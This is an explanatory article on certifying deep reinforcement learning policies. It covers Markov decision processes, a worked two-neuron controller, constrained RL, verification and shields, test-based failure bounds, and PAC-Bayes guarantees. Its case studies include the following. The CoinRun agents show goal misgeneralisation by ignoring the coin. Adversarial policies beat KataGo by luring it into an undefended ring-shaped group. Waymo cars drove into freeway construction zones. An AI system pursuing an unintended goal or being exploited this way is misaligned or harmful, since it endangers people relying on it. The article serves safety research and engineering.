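# Provable safety for deep reinforcement learning policies: why success in training is not proof, and which formal methods give guarantees

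## Deep reinforcement learning policies and what it means to certify one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number that scores the outcome. Over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned. The technique became widely known when AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) lists autonomous driving, manufacturing, finance and healthcare among its later uses. In a car or on a power grid, a single bad decision can do lasting harm, and a long run of good decisions does not rule out a bad one. Research on provable safety therefore looks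 for mathematical proof that a system will never do certain things in any situation that the stated assumptions cover.

### The decision problem and the network

The standard mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto say the framework's only real restriction is on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. They call this the Markov property. A car's position alone lacks this property because the next position also depends on the car's speed.

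A policy is a rule that maps the observed state to an action. In deep reinforcement learning, that rule is a neural network. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training adjusts the weights, and once it stops, the network is a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same state, although some policies output probabilities and then draw the action at random.

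A policy and its environment form a closed loop, in which each action affects the state that the policy receives at the next step. A policy therefore influences its own future inputs, unlike an image classifier, whose output doesn't affect which image it receives next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that small errors can compound in this loop, so a policy that looks robust at every step may still end in an unsafe state after a long run.

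### A two-neuron example

A system with a single number as its state is small enough to work through by hand. Let x be the distance of a machine from its target position, and let

next x = 1.2x + u

where u is the action. With u = 0 the distance grows by a fifth at every step, much as a tilting pole tips further over. The action can push back, but only with a strength between −1 and 1. The machine crashes when |x| exceeds 8. Its policy is a network with two hidden neurons:

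u = −(ReLU(0.5x + 1) − ReLU(0.5x − 1) − 1)

When x is between −2 and 2, the first neuron outputs 0.5x + 1 and the second outputs zero, so u = −0.5x. Above 2, both neurons are active and their outputs differ by 2, so u stays at −1. Below −2, both output zero and u stays at 1. The network therefore pushes back with half the distance, up to the limits of the allowed range.

Putting the policy into the dynamics gives a closed loop in which the next x is 0.7x when |x| ≤ 2, 1.2x − 1 when x > 2, and 1.2x + 1 when x < −2. Two nearby starting points can lead to very different outcomes, since the state converges to 0 from x = 4.9 but grows without bound from x = 5.1.

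| Step | Start at 4.9 | Start at 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 4.88 | 5.12 |
| 2 | 4.856 | 5.144 |
| 3 | 4.827 | 5.173 |
| 10 | 4.381 | 5.619 |
| 18 | 2.338 | 7.662 |
| 19 | 1.805 | 8.195 (crash) |
| 20 | 1.264 | |

The dividing line is at 5. If x = 5 + e, the next value is 1.2(5 + e) − 1 = 5 + 1.2e, so the gap from 5 grows by 20% at each step, whichever side the machine is on. From 4.9, the machine therefore moves back towards the target, and after step 19 its distance from the target shrinks by 30% per step.

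Further training could not prevent the crash in the run that starts at 5.1, because the network already pushes with full strength and that is too little. For eighteen steps the machine stays within the permitted range even though the crash is already unavoidable. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, which contains the states that satisfy the constraints now, from the feasible set, which contains the states from which the policy continues to satisfy them. The state 5.1 is in the safe set but not the feasible set, so a check of the current state alone would not detect the problem until the crash.

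### What training maximises

The agent's objective is to maximize the expected return. The return of one run, or episode, is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted. The expectation averages over whatever varies between episodes, such as the starting state and chance events. This average does not show how bad the worst episode can be. A policy can increase its expected return by doing slightly better in common situations, even if it does much worse in rare ones.

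Penalties do not change this, as an example from Sutton and Barto's chapter shows. A robot collects empty cans. Searching is harmless when the battery is high, but searching when it is low may run it flat, which brings a reward of −3 and a rescue that recharges the robot. Suppose, for illustration, that a search finds 2 cans and waiting brings in 1, that a search takes the battery from high to low half the time, and that a search on a low battery runs it flat one time in ten. A robot that always searches then spends five sixths of its time on a low battery and earns about 1.58 per step, while one that recharges whenever the battery is low earns 1.33. The policy with the best return therefore strands the robot about once every twelve steps. With these numbers, a penalty larger than 6 would make recharging the better choice, but the designer would have to know that in advance, and the objective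 would still permit stranding whenever the extra cans outweighed the penalty.

Constrained reinforcement learning treats safety as a separate constraint instead of as part of the reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a non-negative cost as well as a reward, and the agent must maximise expected return while keeping the expected total cost of an episode below a limit d. Several well-known algorithms do this, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which approximately enforces the limit at each policy update, and Lagrangian methods, which add the cost to the objective with a weight that rises while the average cost is above the limit. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reviews these algorithms and notes that they all constrain expected cost.

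Suppose that a crash has cost c, that nothing else has a cost, and that a share p of all episodes ends in a crash. The expected cost per episode is pc, so a policy meets the limit d as long as p is at most d/c. With a limit of 25 and a crash cost of 100, one episode in four may end in a crash.

Suppose each crash of the two-neuron policy has a cost of 1, the average cost per episode may not exceed 0.01, and the starting point is drawn uniformly from −5.05 to 5.05. The machine eventually crashes from every start below −5 or above 5. Those starts cover a total length of 0.1 out of 10.1, or 0.99% of the range. The policy therefore meets the limit even though it crashes about 9,900 times in a million episodes.

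Measurements on trained policies agree with the arithmetic. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) evaluated five standard algorithms on simulated robot navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, running each final policy for 100 episodes. On the one task that all five algorithms shared, CPO met the limit on average, with a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. The other four algorithms exceeded the limit even on average, with mean costs from 47 to 55. Across three tasks, the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In the navigation tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried tightening the constraints, the policies stopped earning reward before their worst episodes came within the limit. In simulated walking and running, however, several methods brought the worst episodes under control while keeping a high return.

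Besides limits on averages, researchers have formulated limits on the probability of a violation, on the cost in every state, and on the total cost of almost every run. In principle, a limit of zero on the expected cost of crashes would also rule them out, apart from events of probability zero. The difficulty is then finding a policy that is sure to satisfy the constraint. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) formulate the problem a designer would want to solve, which is to maximise average return while meeting a safety condition at every step from every start. They observe that policies from constrained optimisation generally come with no formal guarantee of meeting such a condition. The optimiser estimates from samples whether a policy satisfies the constraint, and the estimate may be wrong.

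### What a guarantee has to state

A proof needs an exact statement to prove, called the specification, which sets out what the system must always do or never do. Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must visit two offices again and again, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and eventually reach the break room.

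Computer scientists divide such requirements into safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formalized the distinction by treating a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. A sequence that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For a liveness property, every finite sequence of states can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

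For the machine, "|x| never exceeds 8" is a safety property, and "|x| eventually falls below 0.1" is a liveness property. If x starts at exactly 5, the next value is 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, so the machine stays there forever. This run satisfies the safety property but violates the liveness property.

One logged crash is enough to refute a safety claim, but no finite log can refute a liveness claim. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Könighofer and colleagues count "the drone must reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, because the drone has failed if it hasn't reached the target when the 30 minutes are up. To prove safety, one shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it, whereas to prove liveness, one shows that some quantity keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

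Stability, a concept from control theory, describes how a system behaves after a small disturbance. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) defines three grades of it. A target point is stable if the system stays within any chosen distance of it, provided that it starts close enough. The point is asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it, and exponentially stable if the distance shrinks at least as fast as a fixed geometric rate. The two-neuron policy makes the point 0 exponentially stable, since from any start with |x| at most 2 the distance after k steps is 0.7 to the power k times the original distance. The closed loop also has an unstable resting point at 5. Stability is a local property and does not establish how far away the machine can start and still return, which is what the region of attraction describes.

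Certifying a policy means proving a claim with four parts: the policy, a dynamics model (a mathematical description of how the state changes after each action), a set of starting states, and a specification. One such claim about the machine is that if the distance |x| starts at 4.9 or less, it never exceeds 8. To prove this, first suppose |x| is at most 2. The next value is 0.7x, which is no further from zero. If x is between 2 and 4.9, the next value, 1.2x − 1, is positive and smaller than x, because 0.2x is less than 1. The same argument holds for negative values by symmetry. The distance therefore never grows, so it never exceeds 8. This proof covers infinitely many starting points and runs of any length. The claim would be false with 5.1 in place of 4.9, even with the same network and dynamics.

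### Three ways to obtain a guarantee

Practical networks have too many neurons for a proof by inspection. Engineers instead build the system so that the specification holds, check a policy after training, or correct its actions while it runs.

Training cannot produce a policy that violates a specification built into the network, whereas penalties only discourage violations. In the simulations of *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026), a standard network trained with a heavy penalty still committed some violations, while the paper's own architecture satisfied all the constraints it was trained on. HardNet, an earlier architecture whose last layer is meant to enforce constraints, also had some violations in that comparison, so it is worth checking whether each such layer actually enforces its constraints. Yun and colleagues use a final layer that moves the network's proposed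 action to the nearest one in a permitted set, and they train the network with this layer in place. Their theorems assume known, deterministic dynamics. The resulting policies stayed safe in every test on a lane-keeping task and on a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state.

A policy can be checked after training without changing how it was trained. A verification program takes the trained network and the specification, and also a dynamics model if the specification is about whole runs. It returns a proof, a counterexample or the answer "unknown". A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. For the claim about starts up to 4.9, a sound but incomplete method might answer "unknown" even though the claim is true. For the version with 5.1, a complete method has to produce a counterexample, such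 as 5.1 itself. Running a thousand simulations and answering "safe" if none crashes is not a sound method.

Incompleteness usually comes from approximation. Many methods compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones, because it takes less computation than the exact set. If the larger set avoids the danger, so does the real system. If it does not, the danger may exist only in the approximation. Papers classify such false alarms differently. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) treats them as a failure of completeness, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound method to produce only genuine counterexamples. Under both definitions, a sound method must never declare an unsafe system safe.

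Correcting actions at run time requires no proof about the network. A separate component checks each proposed action and passes it only if the system can still be kept safe afterwards. Shields, which block or replace unsafe actions, are the best-known kind. If a policy proposed u = 0 at x = 4.9, the next state would be 5.88, from which no allowed action brings the machine back, so the component would have to substitute a stronger push. The component must also be sound, which in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) means that it may reject a safe action but must never pass an unsafe one. Because this protection can already operate during training, while the agent is still exploring, Krasowski and colleagues reserve the name "provably safe reinforcement learning" for methods that provide it then, and exclude those that only verify the learned policy.

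A system is "correct by construction" if the way engineers built it ensures that it meets its specification, given stated assumptions. The phrase causes some confusion because it has two uses. Manganaris and colleagues use it in its older sense, for programs that an algorithm generates directly from a specification. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) uses it for components that correct a learner's actions at run time. In this second usage, which is common and defensible, the combination of network and enforcer is correct. The network itself may be as unreliable as before, and the guarantee holds only while the enforcer stays in place and its model of the environment captures everything that matters for safety.

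## Why a record of success does not prove safety in new situations

Most trained policies come with a test record instead of a proof. Suppose a policy has completed 10,000 runs without a failure. To conclude that it is safe, we need several premises besides the record. There must be enough runs for the failure rate that is acceptable in the application. The runs must be independent, so that one hidden cause cannot determine the outcomes of many of them. They must come from the conditions in which people will use the policy, and each must last long enough for a failure to show. The policy and its environment must also stay as they were during the tests. We can use probability theory to calculate how many runs are enough, but the other premises are about the world, and more runs of the same kind do not make them more likely to be true.

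### How many runs are enough

Let p be the probability that a run fails, and suppose that n independent runs all succeed. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record is very unlikely, so the record is evidence against large values of p. The usual 95% standard rejects every p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives solves

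(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a policy completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 10,000 runs, the bound is 0.03%, or one failure in about 3,300 runs. A fleet that makes a million runs a day could fail 300 times a day and still be consistent with this record. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one test series in twenty would have no failures. It does not mean that the policy is safe with 95% probability. A single failure among the n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

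*Driving to Safety* (Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) made the same calculation for self-driving cars. Its benchmark for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Aviation uses a much stricter target for its most serious failures, about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would require 342,000 years of continuous operation without a failure for a single machine, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000.

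| Record without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 59 runs | 5% of runs |
| 10,000 runs | 1 in 3,300 runs |
| 275 million miles | 1.09 per 100 million miles |
| 3 billion hours | 1 per billion hours |

A small number of test runs can therefore show that a policy fails in fewer than one run in twenty, but testing it enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours is impractical.

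### Conditions that the tests left out

Suppose an engineer tests the two-neuron machine with 10,000 starts drawn from between −2 and 2. Every run succeeds, because in that range the distance from the target shrinks by 30% at each step. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, which is correct for these starts, since their true failure rate is zero. But every run that starts at 5.1 crashes. If the machine later starts anywhere between −6 and 6 with equal probability, one run in six crashes, which is more than 500 times the bound. The engineer could not have learned this from the log, because every logged run stays between −2 and 2. Machine-learning researchers call such a change between test conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift.

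A test can also miss a crash if its runs are too short. A run that starts at 5.1 crashes at step 19, so a test that stops after 18 steps records a success. A run that starts at 5.001 does not crash until step 44.

The environment can also change while the starts stay the same. Suppose the machine carries a heavier load, so that without any push the distance grows by a quarter at each step instead of a fifth. The dividing line moves from 5 to 4, because 1.25 × 4 − 1 = 4, and starts between 4 and 5 now end in a crash. Tests that start between −2 and 2 do not reveal the change, because they succeed for any growth factor below 1.5. When the factor is just below 1.5, the dividing line is just above 2, so the machine can pass every test with almost no safety margin.

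### Training that leaves the goal open

In these examples the policy meets a state that it cannot handle, but a policy can also act skilfully in a new situation and still do the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, but in the test levels the researchers put it in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from cases in which an agent loses its skills in a new setting.

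A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that the coin mattered little. An agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end collected randomly placed coins only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline agent, which got the coin 55.5% of the time. An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it, and the paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come simply from avoiding enemies and not getting stuck.

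In every training level the coin is at the right-hand end, so a policy that runs to the right and a policy that seeks the coin earn the same reward. No number of these levels can distinguish the two, and either policy's record would look perfect. The rule-of-three bound on the failure rate would shrink towards zero as levels were added, but it would apply only to levels with the coin at the end.

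Varying the training levels helps, and sometimes a little variety is enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. A maze task needed much more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese near the upper right corner, and it kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training.

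The designer also has to know which feature to vary. In another maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The training rewards were consistent with either colour or shape as the goal.

### A driverless record and the freeway

Waymo's robotaxis have a much longer record than any laboratory policy. Their driving system is learned, though not purely by reinforcement learning. By the end of June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million of those miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes than expected at the benchmark rate, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% below the benchmark. Benzinga's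 *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that the robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall than human drivers. Austin was the exception, where the robotaxis had a higher rate than human drivers.

Waymo's human benchmarks cover surface streets but not freeways. The company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. According to the recall report it filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in April 2026, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active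 construction. According to the report, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo changed the software on all 3,871 affected vehicles and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Six days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing this incident and another in which a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company says these incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and its cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

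The favourable crash statistics are compatible with the ban because they cover injuries on streets, while the ban concerns how the cars behave at closures and police stops on freeways. A low injury rate on streets does not imply a low failure rate in those freeway situations.

Waymo's failures also came in clusters, which suggests that they were not independent. In May, Waymo said that its cars safely pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026). If each passage had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of failure, there would be 0.1 failures a day on average, and the probability of seven or more in one day would be below one in ten billion. Seven cars failed on 18 May because they ran similar software and met similar situations. For the same reason, 10,000 successful passages a day amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent tests.

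Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the car on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of the recorded miles. The total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their calculation assumes one unchanged system and no deaths. Before each release, Waymo uses a separate body of evidence, rather than the crash statistics, to decide whether the release is safe enough.

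A company can also close the gap between testing and use by restricting use. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that, after finding its cars might slow down but fail to stop at standing water on higher-speed roads, Waymo excluded additional conditions with a higher flood risk from the approved scope of operation.

### Opponents that look for failures

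Go programs have even longer records of success than robotaxis, and they play far better than any human. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned mainly by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second network trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary won 973 of 1,000 games, although KataGo examined thousands of positions per move. The adversary leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the group because KataGo does not defend it in time. Amateurs can learn to see the danger, and a human expert can carry out the attack by hand.

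KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the training games from positions of this kind. The original adversary then lost all 400 games against an updated network. By the rule of three, that result bounds its chance of winning at 0.75%, but the bound applies only to the adversary as tested. After further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against a KataGo network from May 2023 that had also been trained this way.

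*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested whether stronger defences would protect KataGo. The researchers again found adversaries that beat it, even after more than twice as much adversarial training. One won 91% of games by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and training this adversary took 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which they trained a defender against the latest attacker and then an attacker against the new defender. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new adversary that had not trained against the intermediate versions still won 81% of games against it. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Replacing KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, did not remove the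 weakness.

The defences had some effect. The final defender was harder to beat when it searched more positions per move, and the successful attacks on the specially trained networks won less often than the original attack had. But each defence worked only against the attacks it had already faced, not against close variants. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, since a program that trains only against its own style of play has little chance to explore unusual positions.

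The Go experiments show that a policy with a superhuman record can fail seriously in positions that ordinary play never reaches. An adversary's win rate does not predict how often a warehouse robot will fail in normal use, because no opponent tries to trap the robot.

### Searching for rare failures

Engineers can test a policy by searching for failures as an adversary would. A set of 1,000 ordinary test runs has a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) proposed a faster way to find such failures. Earlier versions of the same agent, saved during training, fail much more often, so the researchers trained a predictor on those failures and used it to choose starting conditions in which the final agent was likely to fail too. On simulated driving and humanoid tasks, this method found failures in minutes to hours, while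 ordinary sampling took days.

The method also estimates how often failures occur, by giving each deliberately chosen run a weight that corrects for the choice. Take the two-neuron machine with starts drawn uniformly from −5.05 to 5.05, of which 0.99% lead to a crash. Suppose an early version of the policy could push with a strength of only 0.5. Its dividing line was at 2.5, so it crashed from about half of all starts, all in the outer part of the range. The engineer therefore tests the final policy on outer starts. Among those with |x| between 4.9 and 5.05, about one run in three crashes, compared with one in a hundred across the whole range. These starts cover a length of 0.3 out of 10.1, or 2.97% of the range, and a third of 2.97% gives the correct crash rate of 0.99%.

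The estimate is correct only if the chosen starts include every kind of failure. If the final policy also had a fault near zero that the early versions lacked, the search would probably miss it and the estimate would be too low.

### An error margin that held for one policy

Distribution shift can occur even when the environment stays the same, because in a closed loop a new policy leads to different states and actions. This policy-induced shift can invalidate safety components that engineers calibrated on data from the old policy.

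Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a safety filter, which changes a proposed action as little as needed to keep a safety condition true. Their filter uses a control barrier function, which scores how far a state is from violating a limit. The filter predicts the next score using a dynamics model learned from data with a Koopman method. This method describes the state by a longer list of features so that a linear formula can approximately predict the next step. Because the prediction is never exact, the filter keeps an extra distance from the limit, called the margin.

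Engineers usually set the margin by conformal calibration. They collect prediction errors on data the model was not fitted to and pick a value larger than most of them. With 99 such errors, the 95th smallest is the margin for 95% coverage. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of staying within the margin. This argument assumes that old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but it assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution.

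The margin covered 94% to 96% of the errors, as intended, on new runs of the policy that had collected the data. Coverage was much lower on policies produced by reinforcement learning. Median coverage was 31% for a simulated quadrotor following a path in three dimensions, and coverage was 3% for one policy on another quadrotor task. Coverage fell as a policy's actions differed more from those of the collecting policy.

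The two-neuron example shows how this can happen. Suppose the machine always stays between −2 and 2 during data collection, so the action is always −0.5x and the next distance is always 0.7x. An engineer who does not know the dynamics fits a model of the form

next x = ax + bu

to these data. Every pair with a − 0.5b = 0.7 fits perfectly. The true values, a = 1.2 and b = 1, satisfy the equation, but so do a = 0.2 and b = −1, which reverse the effect of the action. The reversed model makes no errors on the collected data, so calibration gives it a margin of zero. If a new policy then chooses u = 0 at x = 1, the reversed model predicts 0.2 and the true value is 1.2.

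Kushwaha and Biron found the same fault in the quadrotor model. The policy that collected the data had varied its actions so little that only about 3% of the variation was independent of the state. The fitted model had the wrong sign for the effect of one of the four motors and overestimated the effect of another by 352%. When they repeated the data collection with much larger random variations in the actions, which control engineers call excitation, median coverage on the trained quadrotor policies rose to between 88% and 96%. Coverage was still as low as 18% for some policies with extreme actions, and the medians on simulated walking and running reached only 64% and 53%. Recalculating the margin on the new policies' own data, while keeping the faulty model, also restored coverage, but it made the margins 5 to 13 times as large. For the altitude limits, the motors then had too little power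 to satisfy the filter.

Coverage of 95% per step would not be enough for a whole episode. To keep the total error probability of an episode at 5%, the usual method is to divide the 5% among all steps and all limits. With 250 steps and 8 limits, for example, each prediction error may have at most a 0.0025% chance of exceeding its margin, and calibrating a margin to that level takes about 40,000 exchangeable errors. With the amounts of data in the study, no finite margin met the requirement on the quadrotor and pole-balancing tasks.

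### Testing the whole system again

Kushwaha and Biron therefore stopped relying on the per-step margin for the guarantee and tested complete episodes. They fixed the policy and chose a list of margins in advance, usually from large to small. For each margin they ran 300 fresh episodes, and the margin passed if at most 8 of them were unsafe. They stopped at the first margin that failed and kept the last one that passed. The procedure can certify a controller that is unsafe in more than 5% of episodes only if the first margin in the list with a risk above 5% passes, which happens with a probability of at most 5%. Trying several margins therefore does not increase the error.

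They applied the test to 120 policies they had trained with a standard algorithm, either alone or with one of two methods for discouraging violations. Without a filter, 78 passed, and adding the filter after training raised that number to 114. On the quadrotors, the filter barely reduced performance. On the walking and running tasks, which limit speed, policies trained with the standard algorithm alone passed only because the filter slowed them down, and their average return fell from 7,267 to 543. Each certificate also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so up to six false certificates among the 120 policies would not be surprising.

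The certificate applies to one fixed controller, one distribution of starting states and one environment. On the three-dimensional quadrotor tasks, a craft that was 5% heavier broke the altitude limit in every episode, even with the filter. The same happened when the researchers improved the filter's predictions by giving it the simulator's own physical model of the standard craft. Thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, and the added weight used up half of that margin.

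The researchers then certified policies on a random mixture of normal episodes and five disturbances, including the heavier craft. Of 20 quadrotor policies, 19 passed, but some of the certified policies were still unsafe in up to 16% of the episodes with the heavier craft. The certificate limits the average unsafe rate over the mixture, and the heavier craft makes up only a sixth of it, so a 16% rate there adds less than 3 percentage points to the average.

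The study's own history also shows that test records can mislead. Earlier versions reported a 96.8% reduction in violations on a quadrotor task. During an audit, Kushwaha and Biron discovered that the benchmark software had silently replaced their starting conditions with its own, so about two thirds of the three-dimensional quadrotor episodes began outside the permitted angles. They withdrew the claim and repeated every experiment.

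### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking runs a fixed closed loop many times on fresh runs, checks each run against the specification, and uses the number of failures to compute a bound on the failure rate. If k of n independent runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact upper bound, which is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with a probability of 5%. For k = 0, this is the equation behind the rule of three. The simpler formula in introductory textbooks, which relies on the normal distribution, is useless when no run fails, the case where safety engineers most need a bound, because it gives an error range of zero width.

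The method treats the policy as a black box and works for networks of any size. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for buyers who receive a policy from a vendor without access to its weights or training data. It counts a run as a failure if the policy breaks the safety limit or misses its goal, because a policy that ends every run immediately would otherwise look perfectly safe. It also adds noise to the observations and actions at many strengths and computes a bound for each, to show the conditions in which the policy meets the required failure rate. To keep the runs independent, it resets the simulator to a newly drawn state and draws new noise for each run.

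Successful test runs can establish, with a stated confidence, an upper limit on the probability that a run fails. This limit is never zero, and it applies to the tested conditions and to runs of the tested length. It also does not identify which starting states lead to failure. For example, a limit of 1% is compatible with a policy that always fails from 1% of starting states.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for new environments

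A clean record on the training runs is weaker evidence, because training selects a policy that does well on exactly those runs. The rule of three therefore does not apply to them. PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", can still use training data, but it loosens the guarantee to account for this selection. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2021) applies the theory to robots, where an environment may be a particular arrangement of obstacles.

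The designer first chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies, before seeing any of the training environments. Training on N environments turns it into a new distribution P, and the robot draws its policy from P each time it is used. Let q be the failure rate in new environments. If no training run failed, a common form of the bound states that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of the training environments,

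q ≤ 1 − exp(−(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / N)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution. With N = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 10, the failure rate is at most 0.18%, about six times the bound from 10,000 fresh test runs. With a divergence of 2,000, the bound is 18%. The guarantee is therefore useful only when training changes the initial distribution modestly, which is hard to achieve for a large network that starts from random weights.

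The bound applies to new environments only if they come from the same distribution as the training environments. It also describes an average over environments and policies, so it does not guarantee that a particular policy will succeed in a particular environment. For CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, such a bound could be close to zero and would hold for new levels of that kind, but it would not cover a level with the coin in the middle.

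Methods that use sampled runs to mark out safe regions also assume that the runs sampled in training are representative of those in deployment. Prashant and Easwaran (2026) state this openly in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*. This assumption, which they call "trivial", failed in CoinRun and in the Go experiments. The proof that the two-neuron machine never crashes from a start of 4.9 or less depends on the dynamics model being right and on being able to calculate what the network does in every state in that range, not on how often each start occurs.

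## In what sense a policy network is a black box

The proof for the two-neuron machine works because anyone can calculate what its network does. People often say that larger networks allow no such proof because they are black boxes. Researchers use this term for at least three separate problems, which rule out different guarantees. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, apply it to neural policies that engineers struggle to interpret or audit. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, call their own method black-box because it only feeds states to the network and records the actions. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use it for systems with unknown dynamics.

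### Unreadable weights, query-only access and unknown dynamics

The owner of a network can print every weight, but usually nobody can work out from the weights what rule the policy follows. The two-neuron policy is an exception, since a few lines of algebra reduce its weights to "push back with half the distance, up to a strength of 1". One of the pendulum controllers that Zhu and colleagues trained has two inputs and hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons, which makes about 49,000 numbers with no comparable summary. A reviewer can't inspect weights like these to prove the policy safe or to notice that it pursues the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agents did. Unreadable weights don't rule out a proof by computer, because a program only has to do the arithmetic.

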